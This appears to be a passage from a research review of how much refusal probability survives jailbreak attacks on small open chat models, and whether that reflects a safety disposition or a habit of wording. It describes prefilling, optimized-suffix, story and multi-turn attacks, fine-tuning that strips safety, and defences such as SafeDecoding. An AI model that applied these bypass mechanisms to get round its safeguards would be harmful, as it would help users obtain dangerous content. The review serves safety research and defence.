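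These results are weaker evidence about residual refusal than they look. Many attacks failed because the model openly refused, and once a model has written "I can't", refusal words score well for the next few tokens. The test therefore largely uses the start of a refusal to predict the rest. The margin measured before the reply begins avoids this problem, but its AUC was only 0.680.

The refusal half of the margin, which is closest to residual refusal probability, had an AUC of just 0.622 when Park and colleagues used it alone. The two halves have a correlation of 0.979 because all logits shift from step to step. Subtracting one half from the other removes this shared movement, and so does softmax. Refusal probabilities should therefore do better than raw refusal logits, and they did on 60 attacked Llama prompts, where the log-probability of refusal tokens had an AUC of 0.915, close to the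 margin's 0.932.

On the same prompts, however, entropy reached 0.898. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability, regardless of which words receive it. Few of these attacks succeeded, so the figures are imprecise, but much of what refusal tokens appear to reveal may be the model's general uncertainty about how to begin its response.

Pooling the figures also hides large differences between models. For Llama under the suffix attack, the five-token margin had an AUC of 0.964, though only five attacks succeeded. For Qwen under the same kind of attack, 46 of 60 succeeded, and every summary of the logits had an AUC between 0.51 and 0.55, which made them almost useless for distinguishing successful attacks from failed ones.

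Some of that failure may come from errors in the success labels, which limit how well any measure of refusal can appear to predict success. Two of the researchers read 240 replies, chosen to include many on which automatic judges had disagreed, and classed 108 as ambiguous or partial. On the other 132, which were clear, the classifier that supplied the success labels agreed with the researchers 102 times.

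Park and colleagues also compared the margin with the models' hidden states. For each model, they took the average difference between hidden states on harmful and harmless prompts at a middle layer, and measured how far each step of a reply moved in that direction. A higher margin should go with less movement in the harmful direction, and it did in ten of the twelve combinations of model and attack. The correlation was strong for Llama, between −0.70 and −0.79 over the first few steps, and much weaker for Mistral and Gemma. Both exceptions were for Qwen, where the correlation had the wrong sign under two of the three attacks.

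Even Llama's strong correlations don't show that an internal judgement of harm drives the refusal tokens, because the margin usually moved one step before the hidden states did. Park and colleagues attribute this to feedback from the words the model has already written. Qwen's hidden states contained information that its output margin lacked. Averaged over the three attacks and the whole reply, the hidden-state measure had an AUC of 0.728, compared with 0.551 for the margin.

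They also turned the margin into a rule for stopping attacks. If the margin has not turned negative within the first five tokens, the system halts the reply and substitutes a standard refusal. The rule cut attack success from 39.6% to 13.1%. It never halted replies to harmless requests in plain form, but it halted 46% of replies to harmless requests in an attack format. A stricter version, which also required a sign of harm before the reply began, reduced these false halts to 12.6% but lowered attack success by 17.1 percentage points instead of 26.5.

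The detailed results make the rule less useful as evidence about refusal. It had no effect on the multi-turn attack in any of the four models. On Qwen, it cut the suffix attack's success rate from 76.7% to 8.3%, but the timing of the margin there was barely related to success, so the rule presumably halted most replies whether or not the attack had worked. It halted no replies to plain harmless requests, which is also odd, because it lets a reply continue only if the margin turns negative within five tokens. By this definition, every ordinary helpful answer must have passed through a phase of "refusal dominance", so a negative margin can't simply mean that the model is refusing.

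These measurements are hard to repeat on a commercial model. Park and colleagues simulated an interface that returns only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, and found that 2% to 3% of their refusal tokens were among those 20. A margin calculated from the 20 tokens was almost uncorrelated with the full margin. Studies of residual refusal therefore rely mainly on open models, which are usually smaller.

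### Base models as a second baseline

Comparing a harmful request with a harmless one can show that residual refusal responds to something about the harmful request. To determine whether safety training produced that response, researchers also need to know what the model would have done before the training.

In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions, all of which are now old. The base models refused 48% of them on average, and the chat models 90%. Both kinds of model refused only 3% of harmless requests.

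Two of the base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, came out after ChatGPT, so their pretraining text may have included ChatGPT's refusals. The third, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on web pages gathered before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt. Some were claims that it didn't understand or didn't know how, which Kissane and colleagues call "incompetent refusals". A commenter on the post guessed that sentences like "Sorry, I can't help with that. I don't know how to" are common on the internet.

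If so, the remaining probability on "Sorry" might have little to do with disapproval. Most people don't know how to do most of the dangerous things in these tests, so a model that predicts what people write would assign more probability to admissions of ignorance after a harmful request than after a question about yoga. The difference between harmful and harmless requests would then be real, but it would reflect difficulty instead of harm. Harmless questions that few people can answer would be a useful control.

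Lawrence Chan questioned how "pure" these base models were, commenting that developers now often filter pretraining text or add synthetic text to it. The Qwen2 report, for example, describes pretraining on some text written by earlier Qwen models and on instructions paired with answers. Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data, which may have removed many examples of people complying with harmful requests. Kissane and colleagues accepted this as a limitation.

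Another commenter tried Pythia 12B, a base model whose pretraining data are public. It refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant". When the prompt began with Vicuna's system prompt, which describes a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, often by saying it was unable to comply. A base model predicts what the character in its prompt would write next, and another commenter remarked that it would portray a henchman as having fewer scruples than an assistant.

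Newer tests show how much the refusal rate depends on the details of the test. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), the base version of Llama-3.1-8B refused 21% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones, while the chat version refused 98% of harmful requests and no harmless ones. Yu and colleagues' figure for the closely related Llama-3-8B base model, mentioned earlier, was 48%. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), the base model Olmo-3-7B gave harmful replies to 42.4% of XSTest's unsafe prompts after one form of the opening "Okay", and to 0.2% after another form that differed only in punctuation and spacing.

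The pretraining text also affects the baseline. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports on base models with regular reflections on safety mixed into their pretraining data. Before any fine-tuning, a set of attacks succeeded 9.89% of the time without the reflections, and 2.92% and 1.01% of the time with two versions of them. A base model trained on refusal dialogues, like those in *Safety Pretraining*, can't stand in for a model without safety training.

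Pretraining may supply much of the link between harm and refusal in chat models. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, fine-tuned base models on replies without the requests that prompted them. When the replies included refusals, the models still learned to reject unsafe requests, so the link between the two must have come from pretraining.

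A fair comparison therefore gives the base model the same prompt as the chat model, including the attack, and tries several ways of labelling the speakers. Chat models trained to comply with everything, such as the uncensored Dolphin model, are another comparison because they handle the chat format more naturally than base models do. If a chat model under attack gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.6% and its base model gives it 0.5%, safety training has added very little to the residual probability, even if the probability after a harmless request is 0.02%.

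### When the noise reading holds

Park and colleagues' figures allow a more direct test of the noise reading than their predictions of success do. For each combination of model and attack, they compare the average margin $M$ for successful attacks with the averages for all harmful requests and for harmless requests in the same attack format:

$$\mathrm{RP} = \frac{M_{\text{success}} - M_{\text{harmful}}}{M_{\text{harmless}} - M_{\text{harmful}}}$$

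An RP of 1 means successful attacks look just like harmless requests. For Qwen under the suffix attack, the margin before the reply began averaged 7.13 on all harmful requests and 12.80 on harmless ones, and RP was 0.01. The successful attacks therefore averaged about 7.2, which is 5.6 lower than the harmless requests. The table gives this difference for every combination, with the number of successful attacks in brackets. A positive number means refusal was stronger relative to compliance when the request was harmful, even though the attack succeeded.

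| Model | Optimized suffix | Story template | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 (5) | 1.3 (33) | 1.0 (3) |
| Mistral 7B | 1.1 (34) | 0.1 (48) | 0.4 (3) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.6 (46) | 4.0 (35) | 0.6 (24) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.0 (20) | 0.6 (23) | 4.6 (11) |

The noise explanation fails where this difference is large and is measured over a reasonable number of attacks, as it is for Qwen under the suffix and story attacks and for Gemma under the suffix attack. A difference of 5.6 in average logits makes a typical refusal token about 270 times more likely, relative to a typical compliance token, than it is for a harmless request. Chance variation between prompts is a poor explanation for a gap that large.

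Noise is a much better explanation for Mistral under the story attack. Of 60 attacks, 48 succeeded, and the scores before the reply were almost the same for harmful and harmless requests, so any probability left on "Sorry" had no visible connection with harm. Llama's scores under the suffix attack show no difference either, but only five attacks succeeded, which is too few to draw a conclusion.

Qwen under the suffix attack is the most instructive case because it has the largest difference in the table and the least predictive output scores. Harmful requests clearly changed the first-token scores, so the residual refusal probability responds to the request and isn't just noise. But the size of that change had almost no bearing on which attacks succeeded, so the residual is little better than noise for predicting whether Qwen will give a harmful answer.

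The comparison also becomes less reliable once the reply begins. When the margins for Mistral and Qwen under the suffix attack were averaged over the whole reply, they leaned towards refusal on harmless requests and compliance on harmful ones. Park and colleagues attribute this to the attack's format. If the margin measured reluctance to cause harm, we would expect the opposite pattern.

Even the large differences before the reply could arise without any concern about harm. The refusal list contains "illegal", "harmful" and "dangerous", and a dangerous topic could by itself make those words more likely. Park and colleagues kept the attack format constant, but they did not use equally alarming language in their harmless requests, so a model that had only learned to associate certain words with "Sorry" could produce the same table.

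## The case that refusal is a habit of wording

The case for the wording-habit reading, which treats the "Sorry" left under attack as a trace of a learned opening, has three premises:

1. Safety training changes a model's output mainly over the first few tokens of a reply.
2. A base model looks nearly as safe as a chat model once someone supplies a refusal opening, so the opening does most of the work.
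3. Whether a model produces that opening depends heavily on how a request is worded.

If all three premises hold, refusal tokens could keep some probability under attack simply because the prompt still contains words that usually lead to a refusal. Each premise has good evidence, at least for the small open models that researchers have tested. The inference from them to the conclusion is weaker, because a change to a few opening words can depend on a lot of processing that happens before the model produces them.

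### Where safety training changes the output

The first premise, shallow safety alignment, comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024). Qi and colleagues compared the chat and base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. At position $k$ of a reply it is

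$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

where $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the reply so far, and the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the two models make identical predictions. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the chat model gives the refusal token 99%. If the base model gives it 20%, the divergence is about 1.54. If the base model gives it 98%, the divergence is only 0.003.

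Qi and colleagues measured this by having a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. They then compared what the chat and base models predicted at each token of those answers. The predictions differed much more over the first few tokens than later. Once part of a harmful answer is in place, the chat model predicts the rest much as the base model would.

A model can therefore look safe while still being easy to lead into harmful answers. In the extreme case that Qi and colleagues describe, a model assigns the first token of a harmful answer a probability of 0 and the rest, given that token, a probability of 1. The whole answer then has a probability of 0, so the model passes any test in which it writes its own opening. When they supplied Llama 2's chat model with the first five tokens of harmful answers, it produced harmful content 42% of the time,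 rising to 57% with forty tokens. The rate levelled off well below 100%, but safety training may have little to do with this, because the base model gave harmful answers to only 69% of the same requests when it wrote its own opening.

Fine-tuning gives further evidence that the opening matters. Qi and colleagues trained the Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples, and after six updates the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. The predictions for the first few tokens changed most. When they repeated the training with a penalty for changing the original model's predictions, applied mainly to the first five tokens, the share ended at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty.

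This early peak isn't specific to safety. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* measured how reinforcement learning on mathematics changed two base models, and the divergence again peaked within the first two tokens. For one of them, Olmo-3-7B, supplying a two-token opening raised its score on a mathematics test from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% scored by the version trained with reinforcement learning. The opening triggered a way of working that the base model already had, so the model's mathematical ability doesn't consist of those two tokens.

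### What a refusal opening does by itself

Refusals are highly repetitive. On the same 330 requests, Llama 2's chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma's opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Qi and colleagues supplied openings like these to the base models and measured how often the finished reply was harmful:

| Opening supplied | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
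|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With no opening supplied, the chat models gave harmful answers to 0% and 2.1% of the requests. The base models came close to these rates when given the longest opening, but their rates were clearly higher when the opening was only an apology. Qi and colleagues argue that because base models already tend to keep refusing once a response opens with a refusal, safety training can take the shortcut of making a few opening phrases more likely.

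However, this experiment used only harmful requests, so a model that refuses everything would score perfectly. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* reports a similar test on Olmo-3-7B with both the safe and the unsafe prompts in XSTest. With no opening supplied, the base model refused 56% of the unsafe requests and 5.5% of the safe ones. With "I'm sorry" supplied, those rates rose to 99% and 89%.

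So the opening makes a base model refuse, but it doesn't make the model discriminate. The probability of a refusal that starts with opening $c$ and continues with $y$ is

$$P(c, y \mid x) = P(c \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, c)$$

Pretraining already makes the second factor high for almost any request. A useful chat model must make the first factor high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones, and safety training acts mainly on that factor. The first two premises therefore show where in the reply the training has its effect, but not whether the model sets $P(c \mid x)$ by judging harm or by matching words.

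### Teaching a model to recover

Qi and colleagues also tested what happens when training reaches further into the reply. They wrote 256 examples in which a harmful request is refused. Half of the time the refusal came at once, and otherwise it interrupted a harmful answer after 1 to 100 tokens. They trained Llama 2's chat model on these examples and, to keep it helpful, on its own earlier answers to harmless requests.

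| Attack success rate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized suffix, same 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimized suffix, a second set of requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, same 330 requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The divergence from the base model rose at later tokens, as intended, and the model lost little helpfulness, with its replies beating those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% before. The training never included optimized suffixes, yet they succeeded less often afterward, which suggests that they work partly by getting the model past the opening of its reply. On the original requests, though, they still succeeded about half as often as before.

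The model may have learned from these examples to notice harm in its own replies, or it may have picked up a second habit of breaking off after text of a certain kind. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Gemma 2 9B with this sort of training by supplying 500 tokens of a harmful answer. This version refused to continue 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests, while the ordinary chat model refused at most 1.3% of the time. A phrase tied to the start of a reply could not produce refusal rates that high. But refusals became rarer as the harmful text grew longer, and a model that objected to the harm itself should object more to 500 tokens of it than to 20.

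### Why training might stop at the opening

Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. People who write example refusals don't begin them with half of a harmful answer. Reinforcement learning scores replies the model writes itself, so once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening for the training to penalize.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation based on how the training works. Lyu, Cai and colleagues use "autoregressive consistency" for a model's tendency to continue a reply the way it began. In its strict form, the term means that after some position $t_c$, the base model gives the actual next token of a training reply a probability above $1-\varepsilon$, for some small $\varepsilon$.

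Training changes a model in proportion to its errors. In supervised fine-tuning, the push on the correct token's logit is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. If a base model gives "Sorry" a probability of 2%, this factor is 0.98. If it gives a token a few words later in the refusal 99%, the factor is 0.01, so training on that token barely changes the model.

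Lyu and colleagues turn this into a bound. When the next token has a probability above $1-\varepsilon$,

$$\|\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{\le t})\| < C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$$

The left side measures how much the model's prediction shifts when its weights $\theta$ change slightly, and $C$ limits how strongly the logits respond to the weights. A theorem extends the result from a single update to a whole training run, for supervised fine-tuning and for a common form of preference optimization. It assumes that training starts from the base model, takes sufficiently small steps, and never enters a very steep or sharply curved region. Under these assumptions, predictions at later positions stay close to those of the base model, which is what shallow alignment means.

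Real models don't meet the strict condition. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, Lyu and colleagues found that the probability of the next token rises sharply after the first few positions but settles at around 0.5. They point out that this is high for ordinary prose, where many wordings are possible, and treat it as support for a softer version of the claim. But if $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the bound equals $C$, which already holds for any token. The softer version therefore rests on the intuition that a token with a probability of 50% produces a weaker push than one with a probability of 2%. That may not be enough, because refusals can run to hundreds of tokens, and many weaker pushes can outweigh a few strong ones.

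*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives a different reason. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parts of the model that handle them receive corrections from many positions. This would concentrate the changes early even if the later tokens were hard to predict. Neither mechanism depends on the training being about safety, which fits the early peak after training on mathematics.

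### How little has to change

Shallow alignment is a claim about positions in a reply. The superficial alignment hypothesis of Zhou and colleagues is the broader claim that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly adjusts its style. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) objects that the hypothesis lacked a precise definition and supplies one based on the shortest program that performs a task well. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that access to a pretrained model makes that program drastically shorter. For mathematics, translation and following instructions, a program of less than a kilobyte was enough once a model had been through its later training, though such a small addition can still trigger complex behaviour.

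In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) eliminated a model's unsafe replies to a set of plain harmful requests by changing only how it picks its words. They froze every layer of Llama 2's 7B base model and retrained only the final matrix, which turns hidden states into logits, to imitate the chat model. Unsafe replies fell from 66% to zero, matching the chat model. Accuracy on school mathematics rose from 3.7% to 14.0%, compared with the chat model's 23.0%.

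This is the best evidence that safety training need not teach a model anything new about harm, but it also limits how shallow the habit can be. The final matrix uses only the last hidden state. Since the altered model gave safe replies to harmful requests and still attempted mathematics problems, the base model's hidden states must already have distinguished the two. They may have distinguished them by topic rather than harm, because a request for a weapon and a sum about doughnuts differ in both. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that such results fit the hypothesis in selected models and settings, but do not establish that later training affects only style.

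### Which words bring on a refusal

The third premise is easiest to test with harmless requests that a model refuses. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) replaced a single word in such requests with a synonym that has no association with harm. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models. Replacing a word that had no bearing on refusal changed the rate by at most 2 points. The meaning stayed the same, so these refusals depended partly on vocabulary.

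Kim and Kim traced much of this problem to the refusal phrase. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests with safe replies, varying only how the safe replies were built. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of alarming but harmless requests and two sets of harmful ones.

| Safe replies used in training | Harmless requests answered | Harmful requests answered |
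|---|---|---|
| Refusal statement, then reason | 39%, 41% | 2%, 2% |
| Refusal statement alone | 48%, 44% | 3%, 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 44%, 46% | 2%, 4% |
| Reason, then refusal statement | 60%, 54% | 2%, 4% |
| Reason alone | 71%, 60% | 2%, 6% |
| Reason that names the requested action | 80%, 72% | 4%, 5% |

The neutral greeting did almost as much damage as the apology, presumably because it appeared only in replies to harmful requests, so the model learned it as the start of a certain kind of reply. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* shows how arbitrary such a cue can be. After researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a stage of Olmo's training data, making the model open with "Chicken" raised its math accuracy from 2.4% to 37.2%. "Sorry" could likewise be a learned signal for the kind of text that follows it.

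Kim and Kim then tied the refusal statement to single words. When they added it only to replies whose request contained "shoot", the share of harmless questions with that word that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%. For "steal", it fell from 64% to 52%. The effect for "kill" was three questions out of fifty, and the result for "money" is hard to interpret because answers to money questions fell sharply whichever word they targeted. The results overall support the view that refusal is a habit of wording, but not every word shows it clearly.

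On four sets of jailbreak-style requests, the Llama model trained only on reasons complied 20% of the time on average, compared with 21% for the one that learned to open with a refusal statement. The model trained only on reasons never learned to start with "Sorry", so it presumably gives that word little probability under attack, yet it was about as safe. Low residual refusal probability may therefore reflect only a model's training format, not how it responds to harm.

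Refusal can be a habit and still respond to meaning as well as vocabulary. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, removed the harmful part from harmful training requests and kept the rest. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. After safety training, a Llama 3 model refused 71% of these harmless leftovers, up from 4%. The rate fell to 45% as the rewording became looser. The drop shows that wording matters, but the model still refused many requests that kept only their general topic. In a related test on Llama 2, the harmless requests that the model refused had hidden states closer to those of the leftovers.

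Models also commonly show the reverse failure, answering a harmful request because its form is unusual. *Mood Matters* (2026) builds on Andriushchenko and Flammarion's finding that refusals generalize poorly to requests in the past tense. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026), the chat model Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 47% of harmful requests in verse and 10% of those in prose. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) used machine translation to paraphrase harmful requests and translate them into other languages, and concluded that testing only one wording per request understates how much safety depends on form.

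Like other cases of mismatched generalization, these failures can't show whether the model refuses only out of habit or objects to harm but fails to recognize it in a poem. Results in other languages need particular care, because keyword matching greatly overstated the success of the translation attacks that Nguyen, Menon and colleagues tested.

### What may lie behind the first token

The first token of a reply could express a decision that the model has already made, just as a jury deliberates before giving its verdict in a word or two. If so, a large change at that token is little evidence of how the model reached the decision.

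In reasoning models, some of that earlier process is visible. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) cut off a model's written reasoning after each sentence and had the model complete it ten times from each point. The reasoning had a causal effect on whether the model refused, so the opening of the final reply partly reflects the reasoning before it. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to write an assessment of the request before deciding how to respond. The divergence this training caused was spread across the assessment and peaked near the decision token. The peak evidently occurs wherever the training format puts the decision. An ordinary chat model has to decide by its first token, so either a careful judgement or a crude cue would produce an early peak.

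A model that doesn't write out its reasoning has to make any earlier decision within its layers. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) examined 17 refusals by Qwen 2.5 7B with the logit lens, which reads a middle layer's hidden state as if it came from the last layer. The word "sorry" never became the leading candidate before layer 22 of 28. The model could be assessing the request before then, but matching the request's words to a refusal also takes layers. According to the paper, the result does not locate the point where the model decides to refuse.

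Zhang and colleagues offer more direct evidence that a model can hold information about harm even when its refusals are shallow. Supplying just 25 tokens of a harmful answer cut refusals from nearly 100% to below 10% in the models they tested. But most well-aligned models began to refuse again when the researchers interrupted the harmful answer with the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The refusal rate of Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, rose from under 25% to over 95%. A simple classifier applied to the hidden states at that marker separated harmful conversations from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy.

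The habit reading can explain this. Refusals in training come right after that marker, so inserting it recreates the position where the habit operates. But by then the model has to respond to a harmful answer as well as a harmful request, and a habit that can do this needs a fairly general way of detecting harmful text.

### What the habit leaves unexplained

If refusal is a habit, something must trigger it. Well-trained chat models refuse nearly all plainly harmful requests and very few harmless ones. A list of alarming words can't easily explain this pattern, because the harmless questions in XSTest contain the same words. Either the trigger is something close to harm, or the habit works alongside a separate ability to recognize harm.

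A habit of opening with certain phrases also doesn't explain safe behaviour without those phrases. Kim and Kim's reason-only models declined harmful requests although they had never been trained to write a refusal statement. In the *Before Retrieval Begins* pilot, training on written refusals also reduced harmful tool calls. Someone who sees refusal as a habit could reply that the models learned other habits in these cases, but each added habit complicates the explanation and makes the behaviour more like a disposition.

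These studies also did not measure residual refusal probability itself. Qi and colleagues measured divergence on plain requests, Chen and colleagues measured finished replies, and the studies of false refusal used requests without attacks. Kim and Kim's models would allow a direct test because they share the same base model, requests and reasons. If the probability of "Sorry" that remains under attack comes only from a learned opening, it should nearly vanish in the models trained on reasons alone, and nothing else should take its place. If those models instead gave more probability to tokens that begin a warning, with the increase growing as the harm became more severe, a habit of saying "Sorry" could not explain the result.

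## The case that a safety disposition survives and is suppressed

One argument that the safety disposition is suppressed comes from a jailbreak defence that seems to work by strengthening the refusals that remain under attack. Xu and colleagues read those refusals as a sign of the model's "inherent awareness" of an attack, and argue that attacks succeed because compliant replies are more probable than refusals. If they are right, the disposition is masked, as a glass's fragility is masked by packing, and a defence only has to amplify a response the model already has.

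Softmax gives every token some probability, so a remaining chance of refusal doesn't by itself show that a safety disposition survives an attack. We would also need evidence that this remaining probability helps prevent harmful responses when a defence amplifies it, or that attacked models show caution in other ways.

### How SafeDecoding amplifies refusals

SafeDecoding, the defence Xu and colleagues built on this idea, combines the original model with an "expert", a copy given a little extra training in refusing. To make the expert, they sampled two replies from the original model to each of 36 harmful requests, covering 18 kinds of harm, and kept the replies that GPT-4 judged to be refusals. This gives at most 72 training examples, and the fine-tuning takes no more than a minute.

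At the start of a reply, both models compute a next-token distribution. SafeDecoding takes the $k$ most likely tokens from each model and keeps those that appear on both lists, raising $k$ until the lists share at least five. Each of these candidates $x$ then gets the score

$$P(x) = p(x) + \alpha\,(p'(x) - p(x))$$

where $p(x)$ is the token's probability in the original model, $p'(x)$ is its probability in the expert, and $\alpha$ is a setting that Xu and colleagues fixed at 3. The scores decide only the first two tokens. The original model then writes the rest of the reply in the ordinary way.

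The table shows results for Vicuna, with attack success measured by keyword matching. The last row gives scores out of 10 on a general test of helpfulness.

| Attack on Vicuna | No defence | Expert alone | SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized suffix | 100% | 8% | 4% |
| Automated search for readable prompts | 88% | 8% | 0% |
| Rewriting by another model | 88% | 18% | 4% |
| Nested stories | 100% | 0% | 0% |
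| *Helpfulness score* | 6.70 | 3.46 | 6.63 |

Keyword matching can overstate the success of a defence that works by inserting refusal phrases, but GPT-4's harmfulness ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, also fell, from 4.7 to 1.12 for the suffix attack. Vicuna dates from 2023, so these numbers are mainly of historical interest, but the method is still one of the most direct attempts to use residual refusal.

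### Where the new refusals come from

With $\alpha$ at 3, the score simplifies to

$$P(x) = 3p'(x) - 2p(x)$$

so the expert's probability counts in a token's favour and the original model's counts against it. Suppose the original gives "Sure" 90% and "Sorry" 1%, while the expert gives them 5% and 90%. "Sure" scores −1.65 and "Sorry" scores 2.68, so the reply opens with "Sorry". If the original had given "Sorry" 10%, its score would have been lower, at 2.50. Among the candidates, more residual refusal in the original model makes a refusal slightly less likely to win.

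The reply can open with a refusal even when both models give compliance a higher probability. If the expert gives "Sure" 75% and "Sorry" 20%, "Sure" scores 0.45 and "Sorry" scores 0.58, because the scoring method boosts words that the extra training made more likely.

The original model's residual refusal matters earlier, when SafeDecoding selects candidate tokens, because "Sorry" must be among the top $k$ tokens in both models to become a candidate. Only its rank matters, and a lower rank is enough when the models disagree, since $k$ increases until they share five tokens. SafeDecoding therefore depends on refusal tokens ranking fairly high under attack, but its success doesn't show that they rank there because the model detected the attack.

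The results for the expert alone also suggest that the expert supplies most of the safety. Mixing in the original model mainly restores helpfulness, because the expert tends to refuse harmless requests too.

Defenders of the suppressed-disposition reading can reasonably reply that seventy-two refusals can hardly teach a model what harm is, or how to recognize it behind a suffix or inside a nested story, so the extra training must have connected refusal to something the model already had. SafeDecoding also left Vicuna nearly as helpful as before, so the expert must give refusals much less weight at the start of its replies to ordinary requests. But ordinary requests differ from attacks in format and vocabulary as well as in harm. Without testing the expert on harmless requests in an attack format, we can't tell whether it responds to harm or to anything that looks strange or alarming.

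A side experiment suggests that the expert could refuse attacks it didn't reliably recognize. Xu and colleagues also used the Vicuna expert as a classifier to detect attacks. None of the nested-story attacks succeeded when the expert answered them directly, but 98% succeeded when it acted as a classifier. Xu and colleagues attribute such failures partly to how well some attacks hide their purpose. Small models of that period may also have been bad at classification. Llama 2, for example, often responded to requests it had been told to classify.

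Dolphin, the uncensored model based on Llama 2, offers another test, because SafeDecoding should fail on a model with no safety disposition to amplify. Xu and colleagues found it so hard to get refusals from Dolphin that they changed its system prompt to tell it to reject every question, then trained the expert on the results. SafeDecoding cut Dolphin's compliance with one set of harmful requests, presented without any attack, from 90% to 66%. It also cut the success rate of the suffix attack from 96% to 24%, but the nested-story attack still succeeded every time.

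Dolphin wrote those training refusals when instructed to, so SafeDecoding can install refusals as well as amplify existing ones. But SafeDecoding worked much less well on Dolphin than on Vicuna, which is some evidence that the starting model matters. Dolphin may also have kept a link between harm and refusal from pretraining, so it isn't a clean example of a model without the disposition.

If the amplified refusals expressed a disposition to avoid harm, the text after them should be safe. It usually was, but Qi and colleagues showed that a refusal opening has this effect even in base models. The exceptions, 31 of 250 replies in which the model refused and then complied, are more informative. Guanaco, another small chat model, apologized that it could not write a science fiction story, then offered an overview of how the characters might discuss the weapon in the request. For the nested-story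 attack on Guanaco, the success rate under SafeDecoding was 2% by keyword matching, but the average harmfulness rating was 2.54, compared with 1.08 for Vicuna.

The remaining probability of "Sorry" is therefore not the same as the remaining probability of a refusal. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) study the reverse case, in which a model refuses while harmful replies keep substantial probability. They build a tree of possible continuations up to a fixed length, use an evaluator to label the end of each branch, and calculate the total probability of reaching a harmful one. The same procedure, with labels for genuine refusals, could measure how likely an attacked model still is to refuse.

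### Warnings that follow the harm

Attacked models sometimes give a harmful answer and then add a disclaimer. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, take these late disclaimers as a sign that models remain aware of harm while they write, but that the drive to continue the text fluently overrides this awareness. The wording-habit reading has more trouble explaining late disclaimers than leftover refusals, because a habit of opening with "Sorry" can't produce a disclaimer that comes after the answer.

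A different habit could, however, explain why a model adds a warning after giving harmful instructions. People who write about dangerous subjects often end with a disclaimer, and chat models learn from what people write. Adding a warning also takes nothing away from the instructions already given. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a taxonomy of harmful behaviour in models' written reasoning, includes safety gestures made after the model has decided to comply.

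Zhao and colleagues therefore looked for awareness that doesn't show in the reply. Where Park and colleagues tracked refusal words from one step to the next, they paused the reply, added the words "Note that this is", and measured how strongly the model expected "illegal and unethical" to follow. If $d_1, \dots, d_n$ are the tokens of that phrase and $c$ is everything before it, the measure is the average loss

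$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(d_i \mid c, d_{<i})$$

A low loss means the model assigns the phrase a high probability. A loss of 2.0, the threshold Zhao and colleagues chose, corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% per token.

The probability of refusal rises and falls within a reply. In one answer to a request about identity theft, the typical probability was about 1% after the introduction, 85% and then 93% during the instructions, and 0.5% after a closing sentence about protecting people's identities. When Zhao and colleagues measured the loss only at the end of replies by an untuned Qwen 2.5 7B, the values for harmful and harmless replies overlapped. Using the lowest loss at any point in the reply greatly reduced the overlap.

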